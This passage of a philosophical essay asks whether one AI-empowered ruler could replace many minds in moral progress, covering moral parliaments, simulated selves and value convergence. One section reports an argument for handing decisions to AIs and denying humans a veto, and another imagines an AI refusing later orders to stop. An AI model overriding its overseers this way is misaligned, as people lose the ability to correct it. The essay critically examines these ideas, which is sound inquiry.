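Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the random groups did well because random selection had made them diverse. Patrick Grim and colleagues found a more serious limit in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). In Hong and Page's simulation, the value of one solution gave no clue to the value of similar ones. When Grim and colleagues changed the problems so that similar solutions had similar values, groups of the best performers could beat random groups. If skill on one moral question carries over to the next, expertise may matter more than diversity.

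The theorem has less bearing on a long-lived ruler than it seems to. It assumes that *φ*(*φ*(*x*)) = *φ*(*x*), which means that further thought from the point where a solver stopped achieves nothing, but a ruler with five hundred years to reflect is relying on further thought to make progress. Hong and Page also assume that no single solver always succeeds, which is part of what Herd and MacAskill disagree about. Without these assumptions, the conclusion no longer follows. The theorem is still useful for showing that many minds help only if they get stuck in different places. A billion citizens with the same education and the same newsfeed might all get stuck in the same places, as many copies of Ruth would.

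### Disagreement about what counts as better

Ruth and Omar agree that D is better than C. Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), asks what happens when people disagree about such comparisons. He describes the search for a just society as a walk through mountains in fog. We can judge arrangements similar to our own fairly well and very different ones badly, so we may climb a small hill and miss the mountain behind it. People with other perspectives can help, since they notice different features of a society and look in different directions.

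But people who see society differently usually also value different things. Suppose Omar thinks C is better than D. He has no reason to move from C, and if he finds D, he will report it as a step down. Ruth and Omar together get stuck at C, just as Ruth did alone. Gaus calls this a dilemma about diversity. People who share Ruth's values tend to look where she has already looked, while people who look elsewhere tend to find options she does not want.

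This is a problem for any simple claim that more diversity means more moral progress. Gaus responds by giving up the search for one ideal that everyone shares. He defends an open society whose members agree on rules for living together but still disagree about what a perfect society would be. People can then borrow from one another where their standards overlap. His conclusion gives a reason to let many people keep searching, but no assurance that they will eventually agree.

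In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) discuss how AI systems should behave among people with different norms. They reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. The quilt comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing patches together than like getting a clearer view of something true. Leibo and colleagues see disagreement as normal and propose managing it through local norms, constant adjustment and many centres of authority.

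If they are right, the ruler's project rests on a mistake, because there is no final set of values for reflection to reach. A ruler who declared the search over would only have stopped working out how people who disagree can live together. But an arrangement can keep the peace and still be terrible. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 managed the conflict between free and slave states in America for more than thirty years, and it did so by leaving people enslaved. To call abolition progress, and not just a change in how Americans handled a dispute, we need some standard besides peace between groups. One candidate is Anderson's test of whether people learned something, which does not require everyone to converge on the same values.

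### Those who cannot press a claim

The mechanisms that Anderson and Habermas describe work best when those who are wronged can object. They do much less for animals, digital minds and future people, and many of the hardest questions about the future concern these groups.

The record on animals is discouraging. Forethought points out that there were no factory farms in 1900, and that by 2025 they accounted for more than 70 billion slaughtered land animals a year. Over the same period, democracy spread and many groups won rights through protest and argument. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people could easily find out how farmed animals live but choose not to, because they don't care about the animals unless others put pressure on them. Adding more people who benefit from cheap meat does not obviously help.

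People who never come into existence have an even weaker position, because they cannot raise the issue themselves. Forethought gives the example of American family size. If the fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might count the missing lives as an enormous loss, while others find this absurd. Whoever is right, there has been little debate about it.

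The problem could be worse still with digital minds, because their testimony might mislead us. Slaveholders were wrong to say that enslaved people were content, and the enslaved could eventually prove it. A digital servant designed to enjoy servitude would say that it was happy and mean it. Some philosophers would conclude that nothing was wrong, while others would say that the designers did wrong when they made it that way, and the servant's testimony cannot settle that disagreement.

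The British campaign against the slave trade before 1807 partly answers this objection. Most of those who signed petitions had never been enslaved, so people sometimes take up the cause of others at some sacrifice to themselves. Where power is shared, advocates for animals can also start with a few sympathetic powerholders, while under a single ruler they have only one person to persuade. But if that ruler cares about animals, every factory farm could close within a year, which no democracy has come close to achieving. The objection therefore reduces the advantage of many minds and makes the ruler's character matter more.

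### Winning and being right

The view that wins a public argument can also be wrong. From a distance, changes brought about by pressure look just like people coming to see the truth. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church received a revelation that its members should stop practising polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought uses this case to show how outward conformity can turn into sincere belief, and adds that many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to.

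We are also poor judges of how well the contest has gone. Our values came out of it, so history seems to have been moving towards them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill accepted that this should make us doubt modern Western values, and said that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies that needed people's labour. In that case, they might decline once machines do the work.

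Hanno Sauer is more hopeful. In *Moral Teleology*, he argues that certain social mechanisms, combined with the right institutions, consistently push societies towards moral improvement. If so, moral progress is less of an accident than MacAskill fears. But it still depends on having those institutions, and Sauer's standard of improvement still needs a defence that someone from a defeated tradition could accept.

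Anderson's test is useful here because it does not count every victory as moral progress. The Mormon case fails the test, at least on Forethought's account, because the federal government applied pressure but offered no new reason. The end of British slavery does better, because testimony and the experience of emancipation showed people that some of their beliefs were false. The test supports particular kinds of contact between people more than it supports competition itself. A society of many powerholders may have very little of that contact if they mostly threaten or ignore one another.

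None of this favours the ruler in particular, because the ruler's starting values came out of the same history of wars, conversions and luck as everyone else's. To discard the accidental ones, the ruler would need to find out which had never been fairly challenged.

### If machines do the persuading

AI may weaken public argument even where power is spread widely. If AI systems become much more persuasive than people, companies, parties and governments will have strong reasons to use them. People might then spend their days hearing messages that an AI had tuned to persuade them, and the exchange of reasons that Mill valued could fade. We do not understand well how human debate has produced moral progress, so we might not notice if it stopped doing so. On this view, MacAskill is comparing a ruler with a kind of public argument that may not last long, whether one person rules or power is spread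 widely.

How bad this would be depends on whether people are easier to persuade of true things than of false ones. In a simple model, each side's share of the audience is proportional to how much it spends on persuasion times how persuasive each unit of spending is. If each unit is twice as persuasive for the side that is right, that side wins two-thirds of the audience when budgets are equal, but only a third when the other side spends four times as much. Spreading power more evenly makes lopsided spending less likely, but it does little good if people are as easy to persuade of lies as of truths.

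AI could also give truth a bigger advantage, for instance by checking claims for anyone who asks. Competing powerholders may each prefer to weaken this checking when it gets in their way, and none of them can protect the whole debate alone. A wise ruler could forbid manipulative persuasion everywhere and set up new ways for people to argue. This is probably the best reason to think the historical advantage of divided power might not last.

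A single ruler would have to recognize the danger of manipulation before being manipulated. A manipulator who wants to control a world with one powerholder has to deceive only one person. If there are ten powerholders, and a trick has an independent 90% chance of working on each, it has only about a 35% chance of working on all ten. But if all ten take advice from the same AI model, a trick that works on one may work on the rest.

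## The proposal that one ruler could create the many minds

A commenter on MacAskill's post *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suggests that if AI persuasion is going to weaken public argument whoever is in charge, a ruler could try to build something better. The commenter grants that spreading power has apparently been good for moral progress so far, but doubts that this must continue. A ruler wise enough to care about their own moral progress could "deliberately institute new mechanisms" to support it, with help from AI.

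The commenter also thinks such a ruler might not be so unlikely. Seizing power with AI may take less scheming and more technical foresight than past coups, so the winner's values might be no worse than average. The commenter is quite uncertain about this and doesn't describe the mechanisms. Other writers have described several that a ruler could use, though most proposed them for other purposes.

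A ruler who wants to be good might set up a process to look for moral errors. Its findings are easy to respect when they match the ruler's views, and harder when they condemn something the ruler loves. Suppose the ruler loves Roman history and has filled a star system with digital people who live and die as ancient Romans, including slaves and gladiators. The ruler is prouder of this Rome than of anything else, and the process finds that it is an atrocity.

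The outcome depends on who chose the participants, who judges their findings, who can stop the process, and whether the critics can penalize the ruler for ignoring them.

### Simulated selves

Forethought expects AI to make billions of simulated reflections possible. The ruler could use these to see how their own views would have developed if they had grown up on a farm, or had read philosophy before Livy. If nine in ten of these simulated selves condemned Rome, the ruler could hardly dismiss the verdict as a passing mood.

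The ruler still has to decide what the count means. Forethought warns that some ideas may be so contagious that anyone who considers them will probably adopt them, and that such ideas might also discourage any further change of mind. The warning is about non-moral ideas, but the same could be true of moral ones, and a self that reflects for a million years has plenty of time to encounter one. If the simulated selves agree, they may have found the truth or they may all have adopted the same contagious idea, and a ruler who loves Rome will want to believe the second explanation.

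Every participant is a version of the ruler, and none of them has been a slave. The ruler picks the starting points, reads the results and can end any simulation. The power to start again is also dangerous, because the ruler can repeat the process until it gives a welcome verdict. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of condemning Rome, and the ruler orders a new round whenever the verdict seems wrong. If the rounds are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first twenty will approve of Rome. Even an honest ruler could end up accepting that approval, by searching the unwelcome verdicts for faults and not checking the first welcome one.

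### Champions for every view

Simulated selves may all overlook something that a person with very different values would have noticed. Forethought's superreflectors, who are probably rather rare, try to avoid this by having their AIs argue for every value system, known or newly invented. For example, nearly everyone might think that only conscious experience matters, yet want to pursue some quite different kind of good if they knew about it. In a world of many powerholders, someone with a rare view could use their own AIs to develop it and persuade others. Forethought expects one superreflector to achieve everything that these advocates would, and more.

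The gladiators would get an excellent advocate, but the ruler can't listen to every advocate. If the AIs invent a million value systems and the ruler spends an hour on each, the hearings will take about 342 years at eight hours a day with no days off. So an AI has to choose which views reach the ruler. Forethought's superreflector looks for insights that the ruler or other powerholders might endorse on reflection. Here there are no other powerholders, so the AI will pass on the case against Rome only if it predicts that this ruler could come to accept it.

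Forethought also describes a separate benefit of having many powerholders, who meet equals who disagree with them and don't depend on their goodwill. It does not claim that a superreflector could replace these encounters. The AI that speaks for the gladiators has no resources of its own to bargain with, so if the ruler finds its case fascinating but goes back to the arena, it can only argue again.

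### A parliament in the head

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that people who are unsure which moral theory is true could give the rival theories votes. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this idea into an imagined parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be right. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide.

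Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a ban on eating pork. The pie is the right choice under the theory she finds most likely, but she thinks there is a 60% chance that eating it is wrong. The clams are the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%, but choosing them is seriously wrong under the theory that counts all animals. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, which few delegates like best but none strongly opposes.

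The voting rule that Newberry and Ord prefer gives the delegates a reason to compromise. Under "proportional chances voting", an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so a majority cannot safely ignore a minority.

Suppose the ruler has 60% credence that digital people don't matter and Rome is a masterpiece, and 40% credence that they matter as much as anyone. A simple majority vote would keep Rome open, but proportional chances voting would give it a 40% chance of closing. Someone then proposes moving the people out and replacing them with puppets that feel nothing. Each side values its favourite outcome at 1 and its least favourite at 0. If Rome's admirers value the puppet version at 0.9, they will prefer it to the lottery, which is worth 0.6 to them. If the critics value it at 0.95, they will also prefer it to the lottery, which is worth 0.4 to them. Both sides then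 vote for the puppets, and the gladiators are spared because of the ruler's own doubts.

Newberry and Ord don't want to hold the lottery, because it would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supports. They suggest that the delegates bargain as if there will be a lottery, but that the option with the most votes then wins. This works because the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they never find out. A ruler who built the parliament out of superintelligent AIs would have to either keep deceiving them or hold a real lottery and accept the result.

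The ruler also controls the parliament in less obvious ways:

- **Seats.** A theory that the ruler considers impossible gets no delegates. If the ruler were certain that digital people don't matter, nobody in the parliament would speak for them. The parliament can settle doubts that the ruler already has, but it needs help from something like a superreflector to raise new ones.
- **The order of votes.** Newberry and Ord admit that their parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the delegates vote on two options at a time, the ruler can get any of the three by holding it back until the last vote.
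- **The default.** Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, later studied the parliament using bargaining theory. As Forethought points out, the outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if nobody agrees. If Rome stays open until the delegates reach a deal, its admirers can afford to stall.

Newberry and Ord say that fully specifying an acceptable parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. A superintelligent adviser might be able to specify one, but the ruler would still be free to ignore it.

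A deal between moral theories in the ruler's head would also answer only the question of what the ruler should do, given the ruler's own doubts. Barrett and Schmidt (2021), in *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, contrast that question with the demand of public reason liberals that a state act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people. The deal may be sensible, but nobody has justified it to the Romans, as public reason liberals would require.

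### A free public

The ruler could instead let real people argue and then listen to them, as Herd expects. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill imagines a good despot who does this, allowing a free press, local self-government and even elected councils but keeping the final say over laws and taxes. Sooner or later, Mill argues, most people will oppose something the despot wants. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional king. If he refuses, he must either crush the opposition or live with a lasting conflict that he will eventually lose.

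If subjects are free to speak, any of them can criticize the ruler, so the critics may include people whom the ruler would never have thought to consult. Some might be former gladiators, if the ruler lets people leave Rome. But Mill's despot eventually gives way because his subjects can overthrow him. A ruler with AI workers and AI soldiers can let people protest against Rome for three hundred years and still keep it open. Such a ruler has little reason to ban free speech or to act on what people say.

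Mill also gives a reason to expect the arguments to get worse. He thinks few people will think hard about public affairs if their thoughts can have no practical effect. A good despot may therefore do more harm than a bad one, because people grow used to leaving everything to him. Mill probably exaggerates, since football fans argue about tactics for hours without expecting to influence the manager. Still, investigating conditions in another star system for decades takes more than enthusiasm, and people may not do it if they expect the ruler to ignore their findings.

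The public does have one way to hurt the ruler, which is to refuse to admire them or spend time with them. This would matter to a ruler who wanted to be liked, but less to one who was content with the company of AIs.

### Handing over the decision

Under all the arrangements so far, the ruler can read the report on Rome and do nothing. The proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) would remove that option. The essay, a guest post for Forethought by a pseudonymous blogger, argues that humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and change their values in response to good arguments. The blogger expects such AIs to become wiser and more virtuous than people, and to decide quickly enough to keep up with a rapidly changing world. On this proposal, the AIs should follow moral truths if there are any, and otherwise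 act on a compromise among the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. This compromise would be a moral parliament representing everyone's considered views, unlike the ruler's, which represents only one person's.

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only after strong evidence that the AIs were not secretly scheming. They would also have to be good at philosophy, have coherent values, stay open to changing them, and have done well at lower-stakes tasks such as running a company. Once the AIs met these conditions, Bentham's Bulldog would oppose a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People readily correct the errors they don't mind correcting, so they would use a veto to block the other corrections. For example, the ruler might take the AIs' advice on a thousand other matters and veto only the closure of Rome.

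The main objection is that nobody knows how to check whether the AIs are right. We know Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, but philosophers disagree about many of the hardest moral questions, so there is no agreed set of answers to check the AIs against. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building philosophy benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the AIs surpass the best humans. These tests would help most where the philosophers could follow the reasoning and see that it was good, but the case for a handover depends heavily on the AIs being right where people would reject their conclusions.

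The essay favors making an early handover reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. If the ruler holds that power, it is a slower veto, which the ruler could use when the AIs decide to close Rome. If no one can reverse the handover, a mistake in the AIs' values could be permanent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving humans in charge is risky too, because they have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. This is a fair point against treating human control as the safe default, but it does not help anyone tell good AIs from bad ones.

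Bentham's Bulldog worries that people will use a handover to grab power, and isn't recommending any of this to a dictator. One safeguard in the essay is to require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan first. A single ruler would control all the companies, so the AIs' agreement would be a weaker safeguard.

Once the handover is complete, the AIs close Rome, and the ruler can object but not stop them. Because the ruler no longer rules, this case can't show that a ruler who stays in charge could replace many minds.

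### Can a ruler give up the last word?

One side of the resulting dispute holds that final authority spoils any process the ruler sets up. Advisers who depend on the ruler may soften what they say. Even if some are fearless, a ruler who replaces every adviser that becomes unbearable will eventually be left with a tolerable one. MacAskill's post calls for AI advisers that are not sycophants and that encourage people to act on their better impulses, at least when the stakes are highest, but a ruler who ordered such an adviser could later replace it.

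A ruler who can ignore advice might still follow it. Patients are free to refuse surgery, yet many agree to painful operations because they trust their doctors and want to live. Similarly, a ruler who built the process out of a real wish to be good might close Rome even though it saddened them. But this works only if the ruler wants to be good more than they want to keep Rome, and the process was supposed to help when the ruler didn't.

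Some people hope that the ruler's influence would fade over time. In a discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant defends the claim, which another had called "literally false", that it shouldn't matter who sets up a good enough process because it would reach the same result anyway. Even if the claim is true, it applies only when the person who starts the process doesn't keep adjusting it, so a ruler who relied on it would still have to give up control of the process.

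A ruler who foresees the temptation could try promising, before the investigation of Rome begins, to carry out its verdict, whatever it is.

Promises like this have been hard for rulers to make. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models a leader who needs captains to fight his rivals and promises to pay them once he has won. After the victory, he is tempted to keep the money. Myerson's solution is a court where the captains meet, so that if the leader cheats one of them, they all find out and nobody fights for him again. He would then keep all the revenue only until the next challenger arrived.

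Let *R* be the leader's yearly revenue, *W* the captains' total yearly pay, *δ* the rate at which he discounts future income, *λ* the average number of challengers per year, and *p* his chance of beating each one with the captains' help. Paying the captains is worth (*R* − *W*)/(*δ* + *λ*(1 − *p*)) to him, and cheating them is worth *R*/(*δ* + *λ*). Suppose revenue is 100, pay is 20, the discount rate is 5%, and he wins half his battles with their help. If a challenger comes every five years on average, paying is worth about 533 and cheating 400, so he pays. If no challenger ever comes, paying is worth 1,600 and cheating 2,000, so he cheats. With these numbers, he keeps his word only if challengers come, on average, at least once every thirty years or so.

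A secure single ruler has no challengers, so a court of advisers could not hold the ruler to a promise in this way. Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, because that access strengthens potential challengers. A council that studies Rome but has no control over the state would not meet that condition.

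AI might let the ruler make a binding commitment without a rival. Forethought expects superintelligence to allow iron-clad contracts, and the ruler could instruct an AI to carry out the verdict on Rome and refuse any later order to stop. If the AI would obey a later order anyway, the ruler still has the final say. If it would refuse, the ruler escapes the objection, but only by giving up control over what happens to Rome. The AI would be enforcing the ruler's own earlier decision, but a ruler who later wanted Rome back could not overrule the AI, and so would no longer be a sole ruler, at least on this question.

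Binding can also hinder moral progress. The ruler may know much less when giving the instruction in year 10 than when living with it in year 300, and the process may turn out to have been badly designed. MacAskill's post recommends that major new institutions should expire unless somebody reauthorises them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began this way. Its members started to negotiate a permanent agreement after five years, and that agreement came into force four years later. A ruler could likewise accept a binding process for fifty years at a time. But if the ruler expects to live for centuries and alone decides whether to renew the process, they can wait for it to expire. If other people decide, the ruler has given them a share of power too.

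The ruler could give up much less power than a full handover requires. For example, an AI might have the power to suspend Rome for ten years after an adverse verdict, and to make sure the ruler hears from the people who lived there before deciding whether to reopen it. The critics could then impose a real penalty, and a mistaken verdict would do limited damage, but the ruler could still reopen the arena after the ten years were over.

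## Whether different starting points lead to the same values

Convergence means that people with different starting values reach the same values through reflection. The dispute depends more on this than on any other point. If everyone who reflected for long enough came to the same view of Rome, a ruler would need none of the safeguards above, because the ruler would eventually close the arena, as would anyone else with the same power. But if people drift apart as they reflect, an honest ruler could think about Rome for five centuries and still decide to keep the arena open.

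Suppose each person has some fixed chance of reaching correct values, and compare one ruler with fifty powerholders who reflect independently. If the chance is 95%, the ruler will very probably succeed, and forty-nine more people would add little. If it is one in a billion, the ruler will almost certainly fail, and the chance that any of the fifty will succeed is only one in twenty million. If it is one in ten, the ruler will probably fail, but there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of the fifty will succeed. Having many minds therefore helps most when each person's chance is between these extremes, as long as those who reach correct values can use their share of power or trade with the rest.

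If humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, as many people believe, then almost any human ruler would do. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, think it more likely that either almost nobody converges or a good share of humans, aliens and AIs do. A near-best future is such a small target that human nature alone is too vague to lead every human to it. Anything precise enough to do so would probably be a feature of the world, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and would lead aliens there too.

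### Agreement so far

Today's agreement about widely useful goods such as health and wealth may not last. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people with different ultimate values who each rank improvements to the world. Both may start with curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty. Eventually their lists differ, and one person's next step may permanently rule out what the other wants most.

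*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* gives the example of two groups who both want to prevent an AI catastrophe but may disagree profoundly about what should come next. One group thinks a great future must keep recognisably human values, while the other thinks it must belong to successors radically unlike us.

Values have also grown more alike over time. The World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries, finds that societies tend to become more secular and more concerned with self-expression as they industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith points out that moral argument often brings people to agree, even on questions that once divided them as deeply as slavery did. He takes this as some reason to expect that fully rational people would converge in what they want. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an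 unsigned early draft, contrasts him with David Lewis and David Sobel, who also tie value to idealised desires. Lewis left the question open, and Sobel doubts that people would converge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that much of the agreement has other causes. People who hold unusual views risk losing friends and trading partners, and groups that hold them risk war. If this pressure explains much of today's agreement, we should expect less agreement from a secure ruler, who doesn't need to placate anyone.

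### Two walkers

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill compares them to two walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. They must still be close together, but that doesn't mean they will be close after 100 miles. If their headings differ by ten degrees, they will be less than two metres apart after ten metres and about 17 miles apart after 100. People who can redesign their own minds, or who rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities, may set off in very different directions.

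Moorhouse and MacAskill also picture reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of possible views. If two walkers start at the same point on a plane and each take *n* steps of length one in random directions, each walker's average squared distance from the start is *n*, because random steps partly cancel out. Their average squared distance from each other is 2*n*, so they are typically √(2*n*) apart, or about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000.

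One walker can represent the ruler and the other the person judging the ruler. Suppose the judge would call the future near-best only if the ruler ended up within five steps of the judge's position. The chance of this is about 12% after 100 steps, but only about one in 800 after 10,000. In this model, a ruler who thinks for longer is less likely to succeed. If moral views can differ in ten ways instead of two, the chance after 100 steps falls from 12% to about one in 2,000.

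The results are very different if something pulls both walkers towards the same point. Suppose that before each random step, each walker moves 1% of the way towards that point. They settle at about ten steps apart, however long they walk, and at any moment each has about a 39% chance of being within five steps of the point. With a 10% pull, they stay about three steps apart, and the chance rises to 99%. With such a pull, centuries of reflection would help a ruler who started far from the point.

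On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked MacAskill whether a thousand years of reflection might be dangerous, since we could lose whatever we had gained by luck if moral progress were a random walk. MacAskill replied that it isn't a random walk in general, because what the best arguments support affects what people believe, but he thinks this effect is weak.

Other pressures may also shape values, and some would lead away from correct ones. The early draft on moral convergence considers whether civilisations might all end up with whatever preferences make them powerful or populous. A ruler with no rivals would escape that pressure but might also lose a useful one. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss the idea that altruists could slowly come to own most of the world because they save more for the future. They doubt this would produce correct values, since patient people can have bad goals. In any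 case, it requires many owners whose shares can grow or shrink.

### If there is a moral truth

If moral realism is true, rational minds might be drawn to moral truths as strongly as to mathematical ones. A careful thinker could then start almost anywhere and reach them, so it would hardly matter who ruled. The draft suggests this could happen if anyone who has certain experiences can see that they are good. A ruler who wanted to do right and tried a wide enough range of experiences would then find out what to promote. But the ruler would have to be adventurous, because if some unusual state of matter supports experiences a hundred times better than any others, a ruler who never discovers it may achieve only 1% of the value available.

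Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral realism makes people more likely to agree about what is right, but less likely to want to do it. Human desires come from the evolution of one kind of ape, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if a moral truth independent of anyone's desires roughly matched what humans want. Most people may instead find that truth alien.

How a ruler responds to an unfamiliar moral truth depends on what they originally wanted. Two hypothetical rulers, Nadia and Tom, each plan to cover every habitable planet with forest, and both believe this is the best use of a planet. Their advisers then convince them that most of the animals in those forests would starve, and that a different use would be far better. Nadia stops planting because she wanted to put the planets to their best use, while Tom accepts the argument but carries on because he loves forests.

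Philosophers would say that Nadia wants the good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants whatever turns out to be good. Tom wants it only *de re*, meaning that he wants a particular thing, which he happened to believe was good. While they both believed forests were good, nobody could have told them apart by what they did.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people are more like Tom. People rarely act as if they know very little about morality and are eager to learn. They want more of what they already like, which often includes their own power. Someone who has just taken control of civilisation probably had plans for it, and may see an argument against those plans as an obstacle.

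Some philosophers would not admire Nadia. Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* that good people care directly about their children, their friends and justice, and that someone who cares about these things only because they are right makes a fetish of morality. This is a fair complaint about someone who visits a friend in hospital purely out of duty, but Nadia can love forests for their own sake and also want to know if she is making a terrible mistake. A ruler without this second desire has no motive to give up a cherished project just because it turns out to be wrong.

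### If value depends on the valuer

Subjectivism avoids the problem of an alien truth because it ties what is good to what people want. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. A ruler would then have correct values only if they shared your present preferences, including your preference that you in particular should not starve. Idealising subjectivism sets a more reasonable standard, based on what you would prefer after ideal reflection, but the ruler's ideal reflection must still lead to the same values as yours.

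Different starting points would lead to the same values if there were one objectively correct way to idealise a person. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this fits poorly with the usual reason for being a subjectivist, which is suspicion of objective standards in ethics. If you prefer to trust your intuitions, and someone tells you that the correct procedure gives great weight to simple theories, it is hard to see why a subjectivist should say you must switch. Without one correct procedure, each person would reflect in their own way, from their own starting point.

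Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that ethics has too many "free parameters" for such people to end up with the same values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, might want very different futures. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. Our shared human preferences come from a tiny sample of possible experiences, and may give no guidance about the rest.

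Small differences between theories can also have huge effects. The early draft compares total utilitarianism with critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed threshold from each life's wellbeing, so that lives below the threshold count as negative. Suppose a ruler creates a trillion lives with a wellbeing of 8 each, and the threshold is 10. A total utilitarian would count this as a gain of 8 trillion units, and a critical-level utilitarian would count it as a loss of 2 trillion. These two theories are very similar compared with the full range of moral views a person could hold.

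If a ruler had a 90% chance of matching the judge on each of twenty such questions, and the questions were independent, the ruler would match on all twenty only 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that a single mismatch ruins the result, which is too harsh for some questions but about right for those where a wrong answer fills the universe with things the judge considers worthless.

### Living every life

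The argument so far assumes that each person's own reflection, at least, would end in a definite place. Two papers in the journal *Ethics* question this. They criticise full-information theories, which say that something is good for you if you would want it for yourself once you knew everything relevant. These theories resemble Firth's ideal observer theory, except that the observer is an improved version of you.

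David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that you cannot compare two lives properly without knowing what each is like to live. Descriptions may not be enough, in which case your idealised self would have to live both lives. But experiences change the person who has them. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish woman who does not know what else the world has to offer. Someone who had already lived in the outside world could move to her farm, but they would know what they were missing, so they would not learn what her life is like for her.

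One possible solution is to erase the idealised self's memories before each life and restore them all at the end. Sobel doubts that this works. A person who suddenly remembered thousands of conflicting lives might be overwhelmed, and we have no particular reason to trust their verdict.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that people's characters affect what they can appreciate. A timid person and a reckless one could learn different things from the same journey. A mind that could appreciate every possible life would have to be so unlike yours that you might reasonably ask why its preferences should count as yours.

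The order of experiences also affects which values someone ends up with. Carlsmith describes a man who meets Suzy, a fan of the Stoics and of cryptocurrency, and moves to Delaware with her. He reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Had he met someone else first, he might have read the same books later and thought little of them. Ten formative experiences can come in more than 3.6 million orders. A ruler who spent one century in a monastery and the next at war might end up with different values from one who went to war first.

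A ruler could try to avoid the problem of order by sending out copies, each of which lives one life and reports back. No copy's experience would then spoil another's. But somebody still has to compare the reports, and if the copies have changed in different ways, they may not agree on how to compare them.

A realist has a better answer. People can learn geometry in different orders and still accept the same theorems, so order may affect how soon a ruler finds the moral truth but not what that truth is. Subjectivists cannot say this so easily, but they may not need full information. Dorsey argues that subjectivism requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists have supposed. Sobel himself, as noted in the early draft, still accepts a subjectivist view that appeals to idealised desires.

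It is also unclear how much the objection favours many minds, since no citizen has lived every life either. Still, a society contains both the Amish woman and the person who left, and if they share power, each can go on living as they prefer without anyone having to rank their lives. A single ruler who decides which kinds of people will exist has to rank those lives. Rough comparisons may be enough to rule out a society like Rome, since people can know that dying in an arena is bad without experiencing it. But the ruler would need far more precise comparisons to choose the best of a billion possible kinds of life.

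### Which wiser self to trust

If a ruler's reflection could end in several places, the ruler would have to decide which of these possible wiser selves to trust. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to build a world of tiny mirror-like machines that compute something he cannot explain to the ordinary Carlsmith. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could make a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculous mistake.

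Carlsmith would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but his agreement would not settle the matter. In another of his examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist may see the book as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. If there is no independent moral truth, it is hard to say which view is correct.

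A rule for choosing between such selves could come from the facts, from what the person wants now, or from what an idealised version of the person would want. Carlsmith finds problems with each:

- Full information does not settle how to idealise someone.
- People's present wishes about how to reflect often conflict, and can be mistaken. Some people would happily fix their beliefs early and stay ignorant for good.
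- Asking an idealised self how to idealise is circular. It is also too easy to pass as a test, because someone who has been through a thorough brainwashing may sincerely describe it as seeing the light.

A ruler could therefore endorse their process of reflection whether they finished it still loving Rome or hating it.

Carlsmith allows that the different procedures might converge. Even if they do not, his possible selves may have much in common. Few of them would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, and he might reasonably prefer the world any of them would make to the one he would make now. A ruler therefore has good reason to reflect, even though there may be no single right set of values to reach, but other people have little reason to expect the ruler's values to end up close to theirs.

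### Reasons to expect convergence

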